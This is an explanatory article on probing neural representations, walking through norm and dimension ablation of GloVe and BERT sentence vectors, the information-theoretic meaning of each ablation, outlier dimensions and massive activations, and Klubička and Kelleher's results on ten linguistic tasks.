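# Ablating dimensions versus norms to find where a neural representation holds information

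## Vectors, probes and the idea of locating information

Norm ablation and dimension ablation are interpretability methods for finding which part of a neural network's internal representation holds a given piece of information. A network that processes language represents each word, sentence or fragment of text as a vector, a fixed-size list of numbers. A vector can be pictured as an arrow with a length, called its norm, and a direction. Researchers destroy either the length or the direction, train a small classifier on what remains, and check whether it can still predict some property of the text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) sets out the method for GloVe and BERT, two widely used systems for turning language into vectors.

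### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking others into pieces. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trace this process in Pythia-70m, a small open model. Its vocabulary has 50,304 numbered tokens, so "The man I saw yesterday" becomes five numbers, starting with 510 for "The" and 637 for "man". The model looks up each number in a table to get a vector of 512 values, called the token's embedding. "Man" has the same embedding in every sentence, and the model learns its values during training.

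Each of Pythia-70m's six layers then changes a token's vector by adding two more vectors to it. One comes from an attention mechanism, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a small feed-forward network that processes that token alone. The sum after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. By the last layer, the hidden state of "yesterday" has to contain some information about "man", because the model uses it to predict the next word, which should be "is" rather than "are".

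Older systems consist of only the table. Word2vec (Google, 2013) and GloVe (Stanford, 2014) assign each word a single vector, called a static embedding, that stays the same in every sentence. GloVe derives these vectors from counts of how often words occur near one another. Static embeddings can't reflect a word's context. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) gives the example of the verb "make", which is singular in "I make" and plural in "They make" but has the same static embedding in both.

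BERT, a Google model from 2018, produces contextual vectors instead. Its standard version has 12 layers, and each layer gives every token a vector of 768 numbers computed from the words on both sides. These vectors are hidden states, though the literature usually calls them contextual embeddings. Current language models such as Llama and Gemma also have one hidden state per token per layer, but a token's hidden state draws only on the text to its left. Only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole input, so researchers often use it to represent that input. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, uses it to test whether a model's hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones.

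GloVe and BERT produce vectors for words, but many of the properties of interest belong to sentences. The usual solution is to average the word vectors by adding them coordinate by coordinate and dividing by the number of words. For example, two words with vectors (1, 4) and (5, 2) give the sentence vector (3, 3). Klubička and Kelleher averaged GloVe's word vectors into sentence vectors of 300 numbers, and those from BERT's final layer into sentence vectors of 768 numbers.

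Averaging static embeddings discards word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, trained a classifier to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. With averaged fastText vectors, which are static embeddings, it was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging BERT's token vectors loses less word-order information, because each vector already reflects the token's neighbours.

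### Dimension, norm and direction

A dimension is one coordinate of a vector, or one number in its list. The norm of a vector is its length, which can be calculated with Pythagoras' theorem. The two-dimensional vector (3, 4) has norm √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing both coordinates by 5 gives the vector's direction, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and keeps the proportions of the original. The vector (6, 8) has norm 10 and the same direction, so it differs from (3, 4) only in norm. The vector (4, 3) also has norm 5 but has a different direction.

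Nothing changes with more dimensions except the length of the sum. For a vector v with d coordinates the norm is

‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²)

and the direction is v/‖v‖. This is the L2 norm, the usual one. Others exist, such as the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values and comes to 7 for (3, 4). Most research on what vectors contain has looked at the coordinates. Klubička and Kelleher argued that the length might carry linguistic information as well.

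Training does not generally produce vectors with one dimension for plural, another for past tense, and so on. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite an image classifier with a unit that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. A person learns very little from looking at a vector of 768 such numbers, so researchers use a classifier to read it.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a vector. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, the original model f turns an input x into a vector f_l(x) at layer l, and the probe g maps that vector to a property z. Training updates the probe but not the original model.

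The subject-number task of Conneau and colleagues is an example of probing. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books, and an automatic parser labelled the subject of each main clause singular or plural. They used 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers of each class. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the probe is trained to predict the label from the vector. The simplest probe, logistic regression, multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the subject is plural. Training adjusts the weights until the estimates fit the labels. Klubička and Kelleher used a slightly more complex probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which can also detect patterns that a weighted sum cannot.

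A probe is scored on held-out sentences because one with enough freedom could do well on its training sentences by memorising them. Conneau and colleagues also let no subject noun appear in both the training and test sets, so that learning "dogs is plural" during training would not help in the test. Averaged fastText vectors still gave 82.1% accuracy. This is partly because the subject's number is also the most common number in the sentence in 75.9% of the test sentences, so a probe can succeed by detecting whether plurals outnumber singulars, without identifying the subject. The score measures agreement with the labels, however the probe achieves it, and the labels contain errors. A check of 200 sentences put the parser's accuracy on subject number at 88%, and an encoder trained on the same parser's output reached 95.1%, apparently by reproducing its mistakes.

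Accuracy can mislead when one class is much more common than the other. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues got slightly over 65% on Latin, but always choosing the most common value also gives about 65%. Many studies therefore report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for plurals gives two plural sentences scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two singular sentences 0.6 and 0.2. The plural sentence scores higher in three of the four plural–singular pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the balance of classes.

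Klubička and Kelleher found AUCs of 0.81 for GloVe and 0.91 for BERT on subject number. On swapped neighbouring words, the AUCs were 0.50 and 0.94, roughly as expected given how averaging affects each model's vectors. Probing practice has changed little since. *LUMOS* trains a logistic regression at each layer of a language model and picks the best layer by AUC on a development set, then reports results on separate sentences.

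### Why researchers add ablation

A probe can read subject number from BERT's whole averaged vector with an AUC of 0.91, but that score doesn't show which part of the vector the probe relied on. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues distinguish extrinsic probing, which establishes that a property is predictable from a representation, from intrinsic probing, which tries to establish how the representation is organised. Their intrinsic method searches for small sets of dimensions from which the property can be predicted. Across 36 languages, an average of 35 of 768 dimensions was enough to recover a reasonable amount of the grammatical information they tested for, and in English two of BERT's dimensions largely separated past tense from present.

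Ablation addresses the same problem by destroying one part of every vector. A researcher trains a new probe on the damaged vectors and compares its score with the score on the originals, the unablated baseline. Norm ablation gives each vector a random length but keeps its direction, dimension ablation replaces all the coordinates with random ones scaled to the old length, and dimension deletion removes some of the coordinates. A sharp drop in the score means the destroyed part mattered to what the probe could read, while a steady score means the probe could manage without it. Because a vector and its damaged copy differ only in the damage, a change in score is easier to explain than a difference between BERT and GloVe, which may be due to the architecture, the training text or the number of dimensions.

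Ablation can also mean removing components from a network's hidden states while it is running. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this to Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality* and recorded whether the model's answers changed. In Klubička and Kelleher's norm and dimension ablation, only the probe receives the damaged vectors, so the result concerns what a probe can read and does not test the network's behaviour.

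### Present, extractable, used

The literature has often conflated whether information is present in a vector, whether a particular probe can extract it, and whether the network uses it.

Information theory measures how much a property is present in a vector by how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property. This reduction is called mutual information, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues explain that a probe gives a lower bound on it. For example, if half the subjects in a set of sentences are singular and half are plural, the initial uncertainty is one bit. If a probe's average log loss on held-out sentences is 0.4 bits, the vector contains at least 0.6 bits of information about number, sampling error aside. A better probe might give a higher bound, but the amount of information in the vector would be the same.

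Extractability depends on the probe as much as on the vector. Suppose that plural sentences sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singular ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The coordinates fully determine the class, but no weighted sum of them separates plural from singular, so logistic regression fails where a small neural network succeeds. Conneau and colleagues may have met a similar problem with an encoder trained to produce a vector from which a second network could rebuild the sentence (an autoencoder). A probe that had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained was right only 17.5% of the time on those vectors, against 88.8% for the same encoder with random, untrained weights. The words can hardly have been missing if the sentence could be rebuilt, and Conneau and colleagues suggest that the encoder held them in a form too complex for their probe. A low score can therefore mean either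 that the information is absent or that it is there in a form the probe cannot reach, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes of its linear probes.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed images to three vision-language models and asked whether a certain object was there. Probes on the hidden states recovered the colours and the number of the background objects almost perfectly, though the question had nothing to do with them. Solinsky and Pakhomov broke Pythia-70m's hidden states into component features and altered these one at a time. Removing certain plural features from a subject noun pushed the model towards singular verbs, so the network does use them. But plural nouns also carried features that had no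 effect on the verb when altered. A probe for grammatical number could draw on either kind, and its score would not show which.

Tiwari and colleagues measured the gap for a probe that reads whether a statement is true. Removing components that both the probe and the model's output depended on changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing an equal number of components that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

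Information can also affect a network's output in layers where a linear probe decodes it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision network trained to count objects. In its middle layers, transplanting an object's hidden state from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the network's count from one to two, although a linear probe recovered the count from such hidden states only weakly. In the final layers, the probe's accuracy exceeded 90%, but the transplant had no effect on the count.

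A held-out score properly above chance shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. A poor score rules out neither presence nor use. Klubička and Kelleher write that GloVe "stores" information about sentence length in the norm, and others say that a network "encodes" or "represents" a property. "Stored in" means that a probe with access to that part of the vector can predict the property better than chance. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They hold that if a probe predicts from some layer whether a model will refuse a request, one may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there.

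*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which concerns questions about cause and effect, sets a stricter standard for saying that a hidden state "encodes" an answer. A linear probe must recover the answer, and must recover the opposite answer when a minimally different question reverses the evidence. Control readouts, including one along a random direction, must stay at chance. The last condition matters because a random direction can carry information about the input. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that, in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, projecting the hidden state onto a single random direction distinguished two kinds of task 82.5% of the time on average.

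## Why norm and direction are not two separate stores

A vector's coordinates determine its norm, so an embedding's dimensions and norm are not separate stores. Klubička and Kelleher call them two "information containers", which suggests that a researcher could empty one, leave the other untouched, and find out which held a property. But they also acknowledge that the norm is "a distributed property of a vector's dimensions". The norm and the direction can vary independently, but they can still share information about a label, or carry it only in combination.

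### One vector written two ways

Any vector x other than zero equals its norm times its direction:

x = r·u, where r = ‖x‖ and u = x/r

A BERT vector x has 768 coordinates. Its norm r is a single number, and its direction u has the other 767 degrees of freedom, because the squares of u's coordinates must add up to 1. The pair (r, u) keeps all the information in x, since multiplying r by u gives x back.

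Norm ablation keeps a vector's direction u and replaces its norm r. If the vector (3, 4) gets a random norm of 10, it becomes (6, 8), so every coordinate changes even though the ablation targets the norm. Dimension ablation keeps r and replaces u, so it might turn (3, 4) into (−4.8, 1.4), which also has norm 5. Despite its name, it preserves the norm, which depends on every dimension. The usual contrast between "the norm" and "the dimensions" is therefore between norm and direction.

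### What each ablation measures

I(Y; X) stands for the mutual information between X and a label Y, in bits. Conditional mutual information, I(Y; r | u), is the further reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning the norm when one already knows the direction. Someone who learns both ends up with the same total whichever comes first, so

I(Y; r, u) = I(Y; u) + I(Y; r | u) = I(Y; r) + I(Y; u | r)

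Norm ablation replaces the norm r with a random number drawn independently of the label Y and the vector. The ablated vectors therefore retain only the information about the label that is in the direction u, which is I(Y; u). The ablation removes I(Y; r | u), the information the norm adds to the direction.

Dimension ablation replaces the direction u with a random one. The ablated vectors retain I(Y; r), the information the norm r carries about Y on its own, but lose I(Y; u | r), the information the direction adds once the norm is known.

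A fall in the score after norm ablation is therefore evidence of information that only the norm holds, while an above-chance score after dimension ablation is evidence of any information in the norm, even if the direction also holds it. In Klubička and Kelleher's test for swapped neighbouring words, for instance, norm ablation barely changed the BERT probe's AUC (0.938 to 0.937), while dimension ablation left it at 0.556, above chance. The norm carried some information about the swap, but the direction also contained nearly all of it.

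Random lengths also make a probe's task harder, because every coordinate varies for reasons unrelated to the label. The score can therefore fall slightly after norm ablation even when I(Y; r | u) is zero.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, applied the same decomposition to seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on the original hidden states, on the same states scaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. On one sentiment dataset, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with the original states, 92.4% with the scaled states and 53.4% with the norm alone. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling to length 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and norm-only probes scored between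 45% and 58%. For these properties, the norm held little information on its own and added almost nothing to the direction.

A norm can vary a lot without being informative. In Gemma-2-9B the standard deviation of the norm was 53% of its mean, compared with 8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet norm-only probes on Gemma scored no higher than 52%. However, these probes were linear, and a linear probe on a single number can only set a threshold, so it would miss a property that made some vectors unusually short and others unusually long.

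### Redundancy and synergy

Suppose that every singular sentence has the vector (3, 4), every plural sentence has the vector (8, 6), and the two are equally common. Singular sentences then have norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and plural sentences have norm 10 and direction (0.8, 0.6). Either the norm or the direction alone is enough to determine the label. Ablating the norm loses no information, because the original norm can be worked out from the direction. A researcher who ran only norm ablation might conclude that the norm held no information about number, even though it determined number completely. The information is redundant, so adding the amounts in the norm and the direction would give two bits about a label that has only one.

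Now take the same two lengths and two directions in all four combinations, again equally common. Let (3, 4) and (8, 6) be singular, and (6, 8) and (4, 3) plural. A vector is plural if it has either the greater length or the direction (0.8, 0.6), but not both, so the label is the exclusive-or of length and direction. Half of the vectors at each length are singular, as are half of those in each direction. Length or direction alone therefore gives 0 bits about the label, and both together give 1 bit. This is synergy, and either ablation reduces the probe to chance.

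| Vectors | Information they contain | Redundancy example | Synergy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | I(Y; r, u) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| After norm ablation | I(Y; u) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| After dimension ablation | I(Y; r) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the synergy example, the information lies in how norm and direction combine. Norm ablation alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the norm had held all of it, and dimension ablation alone that the direction had. A linear probe would miss the information even in the original vectors, just as no weighted sum could separate the four points in the earlier example.

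Real vectors can mix the two cases. Rearranging the identity gives

I(Y; r) − I(Y; r | u) = I(Y; u) − I(Y; u | r)

The difference is positive when redundancy outweighs synergy, as in the first example (1 bit), and negative when synergy is larger, as in the second (−1 bit). Both can be present even when the difference is zero, because they can cancel. Klubička and Kelleher found nothing as extreme as the exclusive-or, since norm ablation left all their scores close to the unablated baseline.

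### How one coordinate can dominate the norm

Norm and direction are especially likely to overlap when one coordinate is much larger in magnitude than the rest. The norm is calculated from squared coordinates, so large ones count for far more than small ones. Suppose a BERT sentence vector has norm 9 and one of its 768 coordinates is −5. That coordinate contributes 25 of the 81 units of squared norm, or 31%, compared with an equal share of 0.13%. These values fall within the ranges found across Klubička and Kelleher's ten datasets, where BERT's sentence vectors had norms from 7.19 to 13.29 and coordinates from −5.43 to 1.97.

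The norm is also more sensitive to such a coordinate. A small change in a coordinate x_i changes the norm by x_i/r times as much. In absolute value, this factor is 0.56 for the coordinate of −5 and about 0.03 for the other 767 coordinates, which have a typical size of 0.27. The same small change therefore moves the norm about 18 times as far when it is made to the large coordinate. Changing that coordinate also alters the direction. If the −5 became −4 and nothing else changed, the norm would fall from 9 to 8.49, and every other coordinate of u would grow by 6%. A property that shifted only this coordinate would thus change both norm and direction.

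BERT has such coordinates. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) traced them to layer normalisation, the last operation in each of BERT's layers. It standardises a vector's coordinates, then multiplies each by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. In bert-base-uncased, the version that Klubička and Kelleher used, dimensions 308 and 381 had scales and biases at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Because every token gets the same scales and biases, up to 95% of the tokens in a Wikipedia corpus had abnormally large values in these dimensions.

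In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) found that one coordinate, dimension 557, had the lowest value in 96.6% of the token vectors they took from BERT-base. This need not conflict with the findings for dimensions 308 and 381, because Kovaleva and colleagues found that the positions of the outliers differed between copies of BERT-base from different repositories.

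Luo and colleagues attribute the outliers to positional embeddings, the vectors that mark a token's place in the sentence. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with and without these embeddings, and only the version with them developed outliers. But the version without them barely learned to predict words, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 354, compared with 4.3 for the other. It might therefore lack outliers because its training failed, rather than because it had no positional embeddings.

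Figures in Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), *All Bark and No Bite*, imply that the outlier dimension supplies at least 25% of a token's squared norm on average in BERT's final layer, if randomly paired tokens are independent. They measured the cosine similarity of random token pairs, which is the sum of u_i·v_i over all coordinates, where u and v are the tokens' unit vectors. The average was 0.370, and one dimension contributed 68.6% of that, or 0.254. For independent tokens, this contribution equals the square of the coordinate's average value in u. The average of the squared value, which is the dimension's average share of the squared norm, must be at least as large. Averaging tokens into a sentence vector should raise the share further, because the outlier is similar in every token while other coordinates partly cancel out. Timkey and van Schijndel found no dominant dimension in GloVe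 or word2vec.

A coordinate can be large without varying much. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found that the single most variable dimension accounted for 41% of the variance of sentence vectors in GPT-2 and 15% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 1.5% in BERT-base. BERT's outlier thus seems to add a large and fairly steady amount to every norm. Its limited variation still matters a lot because the norm is so sensitive to that dimension.

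Larger language models have far bigger outliers, called massive activations. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that 20 of 24 recent models had coordinates that exceeded 100 in absolute value and were more than 1,000 times the median coordinate of the same hidden state. In Qwen3-8B, one hidden state had a coordinate of 17,664 and a median of 3.14. The square of that coordinate is nearly 8,000 times the sum of the squares of 4,000 median-sized coordinates.

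In such a hidden state, a few coordinates determine both the norm and the direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these states arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add huge values to a few coordinates of a few tokens, later blocks carry them forward, and blocks near the end cancel them. The huge values keep almost the same proportions to one another, so the hidden state, once rescaled to a standard length, is nearly the same for any text. Neither its norm nor its direction can therefore carry much information about the sentence.

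The choice of token therefore matters a lot. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the norm's standard deviation was 8% of its mean across the last tokens of different prompts, but 140% across all prompt tokens, largely because the first token's norm is very different. Averaging all tokens, as Klubička and Kelleher did with BERT, would let one token dominate the average, because a value of 17,664 in a single token still adds about 177 to the average of 100 tokens. Probing only the last token mostly avoids this problem.

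Not every model has outliers on this scale. Chen and colleagues found peaks of only 122 to 956 in four Qwen3.5 models, three of which did not meet their criterion for massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers replaced Adam, the standard training algorithm, and got none of the usual outliers. A result about norms in BERT may therefore not hold for other models, even those with the same design but different training.

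### Normalisation and random rescaling

To remove the norm, Klubička and Kelleher gave the vectors random lengths. They rejected the simplest method, dividing each vector by its norm so that all vectors have length 1, because it removes only the norm one divides by and can strengthen the signal in another norm.

The evidence is a set of correlations between norms and labels. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when two quantities have no straight-line relationship. These are the figures for BERT on bigram shift, the task of detecting swapped neighbouring words. The negative values for the original vectors mean that sentences with a swap tend to have smaller norms.

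| Vectors | Correlation of L1 norm with label | Correlation of L2 norm with label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.39 | −0.32 |
| Divided by their L2 norm | −0.44 | 0.00 |
| Divided by their L1 norm | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Given random lengths | −0.10 | 0.00 |

Dividing each vector by its L2 norm removed the L2 norm's correlation with the label but strengthened the L1 norm's correlation from −0.39 to −0.44. Klubička and Kelleher conclude that normalisation is unsuitable as an ablation and that random rescaling properly removes the information from both norms.

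Dividing a vector by its L2 norm gives it an L1 norm of ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂. Doubling a vector doubles both norms and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the ratio depends only on direction. It is 7/5 = 1.4 for (3, 4) and 14/10 = 1.4 for (6, 8), but 1 for (5, 0). The ratio measures how evenly a vector's length is spread over its coordinates. For BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, it can range from 1, when only one coordinate is nonzero, to √768 ≈ 27.7, when all coordinates have the same magnitude. The correlation of −0.44 therefore comes from the vectors' direction, and an ablation that preserves direction can't remove it.

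The same ratio explains the sign flip in the third row, which Klubička and Kelleher report but don't explain. After division by the L1 norm, a vector's L2 norm is ‖x‖₂/‖x‖₁, the reciprocal of that ratio. A ratio and its reciprocal move in opposite directions, so their correlations with the label should have opposite signs and, if the ratio varies only modestly, nearly the same size. The reported correlations were −0.436 and 0.433.

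For BERT, a negative correlation means that the vector's norm is concentrated in fewer coordinates when the sentence has a swap. An outlier could be responsible. In the vector of norm 9, the coordinate of −5 supplies 31% of the squared L2 norm but only about 3% of the L1 norm, assuming the other coordinates follow a bell curve. If a swap shrank the other coordinates and left the outlier unchanged, both the norm and the ratio would fall. That would match the correlations, but the correlations don't show that this happens.

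Random rescaling leaves the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm unchanged but makes it harder to detect from the L1 norm alone. The L1 norm of a rescaled vector is the new random length multiplied by the ratio. Klubička and Kelleher drew BERT's new lengths from the whole range between 7.19 and 13.29, and that much random variation obscures differences in the ratio. The correlation shrinks to −0.10, but over 10,000 sentences, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of only about 0.01. On seven of the eight BERT tasks for which they give correlations, the L1 norm's correlation after random rescaling is between 17% and 25% of its value after L2 normalisation. One would expect a roughly constant fraction if the random lengths had added the same amount of noise to the same signal.

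This reading also explains an exception that Klubička and Kelleher note. For GloVe and sentence length, random rescaling reduced the L1 norm's correlation only to −0.19. The ratio correlates with sentence length at −0.70, so we would expect some correlation to remain.

A probe receives all the coordinates, so it can use more than the correlation between one norm and the label. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of the L1 and L2 norms, so a flexible enough probe can recover that ratio from the rescaled vector. The type of network that Klubička and Kelleher used would need two hidden units per coordinate to compute the L1 norm exactly, or 1,536 for BERT, and theirs had 100. It could still have learned an approximation, for instance by comparing an outlier with a sample of the other coordinates, but it is unknown whether it did.

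Normalisation and random rescaling both remove I(Y; r | u) from the identity and leave I(Y; u), so normalisation is a legitimate norm ablation. Setting a random L1 norm instead of a random L2 norm has the same effect, and Klubička and Kelleher found no significant difference between the two.

Random rescaling and normalisation differ in how easily a probe can learn from the result. Random rescaling keeps the coordinates at roughly their original scale, which helps when a neural probe's training settings suit that scale, but it adds noise. Normalisation adds no noise but makes BERT's coordinates around ten times smaller. Running both helps to interpret a small drop in the probe's score. If the drop appears with random rescaling but not with normalisation, noise is a more likely cause than the loss of any information in the norm.

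## Replacing one part of the vector with noise

Klubička and Kelleher's procedure, which they call probing with noise, uses two kinds of noise. One randomly rescales each vector, and the other keeps the vector's length but replaces its direction. They apply each kind separately, then both together, and train a new probe each time.

### The procedure

The starting point is a set of labelled sentences with one vector x for each. There are four conditions:

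1. Train a probe on the original vectors and score it on held-out sentences. This gives the unablated baseline.
2. For norm ablation, draw a random length t for each vector and replace x with t·x/‖x‖. Train and score a new probe.
3. For dimension ablation, draw a list z of random coordinates for each vector, as many as x has, and replace x with ‖x‖·z/‖z‖. Train and score a new probe.
4. For both ablations together, replace x with t·z/‖z‖. Train and score a new probe.

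In the earlier example of dimension ablation, (3, 4) became (−4.8, 1.4). This happens if the random coordinates are (−2.4, 0.7), which have norm 2.5 and must be doubled to match the original norm of 5. Every sentence in the training and test sets gets its own random draws, so the only information the new coordinates keep about the sentence is the norm of its original vector.

Klubička and Kelleher draw t uniformly between the smallest and largest norms they observed, and each coordinate of z uniformly between the smallest and largest coordinates. They take these extremes from all ten of their datasets together. For GloVe, norms run from 2.00 to 8.04 and coordinates from −2.54 to 3.20. BERT's ranges are given earlier. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) and *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023) reuse the procedure with extremes from their own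 datasets.

The score varies from run to run because the noise and the probe's starting weights are both random. Klubička and Kelleher therefore trained and scored the probe 50 times in each condition and reported the average with a 99% confidence interval. The fourth condition leaves nothing of the original vector, so they use it as a random-vector baseline to check that the two ablations work.

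### Why noise and not deletion

A researcher could remove the direction more simply by deleting all the coordinates and giving the probe only the norm, a single number. Klubička and Kelleher keep the number of dimensions fixed because it affects how easily a probe can separate the classes by luck. In a plane, a straight line can separate any three points that aren't in a row, however they are labelled, but it can't do this for any set of four. With d dimensions the limit is d + 1 points, so 768 dimensions allow many more accidental separations than one dimension does. Deleting the coordinates would also shrink their probe from about 77,000 weights, with a BERT vector as input, to about 300. The researcher then could not tell whether the score had changed because information was gone or because the probe had become less flexible.

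Statisticians who measure the importance of input variables have made the same choice. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) recommend several methods that fit a new model after removing or scrambling a variable. They prefer scrambling to removal for statistical comparisons, because the new model then has as many inputs as the original.

Lucky separations are a limited danger here because they help a probe on its training sentences but not on held-out ones, and there are about 130 training sentences for every BERT dimension. However, keeping the dimensions makes the norm harder to recover. Dimension ablation preserves the norm, but the probe has to learn to compute it from 300 or 768 noisy coordinates. A score at chance can therefore mean either that the norm holds no information about the label or that the probe failed to recover the norm.

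### Why each condition needs a new probe

A probe trained on the original vectors has learned weights for coordinates that dimension ablation replaces with noise, so it would probably fail on the ablated vectors even if the norm completely determined the label. A new probe trained on the ablated vectors can learn to use whatever information remains.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classifier correctly labeled 76.7% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. They then replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a fixed average value. The original classifier's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new one trained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Since only about 13 points of the 76-point fall remained after retraining, most of the fall came from showing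 the original classifier images unlike any it had trained on.

The same thing happens with hidden states. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which every vector contains the label twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads only the first copy. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), so the old probe no longer works, but a new one can read the second coordinate without any loss. Jiang tested this on small networks trained for tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, by removing from their hidden states the direction a linear probe had used. In 58 of 60 cases, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

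A reused probe's score shows only whether that particular probe relied on the destroyed part. To locate information, we need to know whether a probe of the same kind can perform well without that part, which retraining tests.

Retraining makes redundant information hard to notice. Hooker and colleagues point out that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. Hooker and Mentch calculate the size of this effect for linear regression. When one scrambles a variable and refits the model, the variable's measured importance is proportional to the part of its variance that the other variables can't predict. If its correlation with another variable is 0.9, that part is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so the variable appears about a fifth as important as it would if the two were unrelated. This measured importance is the linear counterpart of I(Y; r | u), the information that the norm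 adds to the direction.

### Results on ten tasks

Klubička and Kelleher used all ten English datasets that Conneau and colleagues built, with averaged GloVe and BERT vectors. They used the same small network as the probe throughout, with the default settings of a standard software library. They say they don't know whether a different probe would have given different results.

The table gives average AUCs. "Norm ablated" means that only the direction survives, and "dimensions ablated" means that only the norm does.

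| Property that the probe predicts | GloVe, original | GloVe, norm ablated | GloVe, dimensions ablated | BERT, original | BERT, norm ablated | BERT, dimensions ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six ranges | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.548 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.505 |
| Word content: which of 1,000 words appears | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.504 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.501 |
| Subject number | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.500 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.499 |
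| Object number | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.499 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.500 |
| Tense of the main verb | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.501 | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.501 |
| Coordination inversion: two joined clauses swapped | 0.549 | 0.544 | 0.500 | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.505 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.514 | 0.775 | 0.771 | 0.500 |
| Top constituents: the sentence's main building blocks, in 20 classes | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.533 | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.509 |
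| Bigram shift: two neighbouring words swapped | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 |
| Odd man out: a noun or verb replaced by another | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.501 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.527 |

With both ablations, every score was between 0.497 and 0.502.

The direction alone gave nearly the full score on every task. The norm alone never scored far above chance. Its best result was 0.556, for bigram shift in BERT, which fell to 0.497 when Klubička and Kelleher replaced the norms as well. BERT's norm did not help with subject number. The scores were 0.907 for the original vectors, 0.908 after norm ablation, 0.499 after dimension ablation and 0.501 after both.

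GloVe's norm was most informative about sentence length. The AUC was 0.948 originally, 0.938 with the norm ablated, 0.548 with only the norm left and 0.500 with both the norm and the dimensions ablated. Top constituents, tree depth and word content came next, though the margin for word content was very small, which Klubička and Kelleher think may be due to that task's unusual 1,000 classes. In BERT, they found that the norm held information about bigram shift, odd man out and top constituents.

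BERT's score on sentence length also meets the paper's criterion, although the paper does not list it. Its average of 0.5047 ± 0.0008 is above both the random-vector baseline (0.5003 ± 0.0004) and the score with both ablations (0.4997 ± 0.0008). So small a difference matters little in practice, but it shows that the procedure can detect very weak signals with 50 runs per condition.

### The rule for crediting the norm

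Klubička and Kelleher conclude that the norm contains information about a task only if the score stays above the random baselines after dimension ablation and falls to baseline level when they also ablate the norm. GloVe's norm meets both conditions for sentence length, with a score of 0.548 after dimension ablation and 0.500 after both ablations. BERT's norm doesn't meet the first condition for subject number, because the score is already at chance after dimension ablation.

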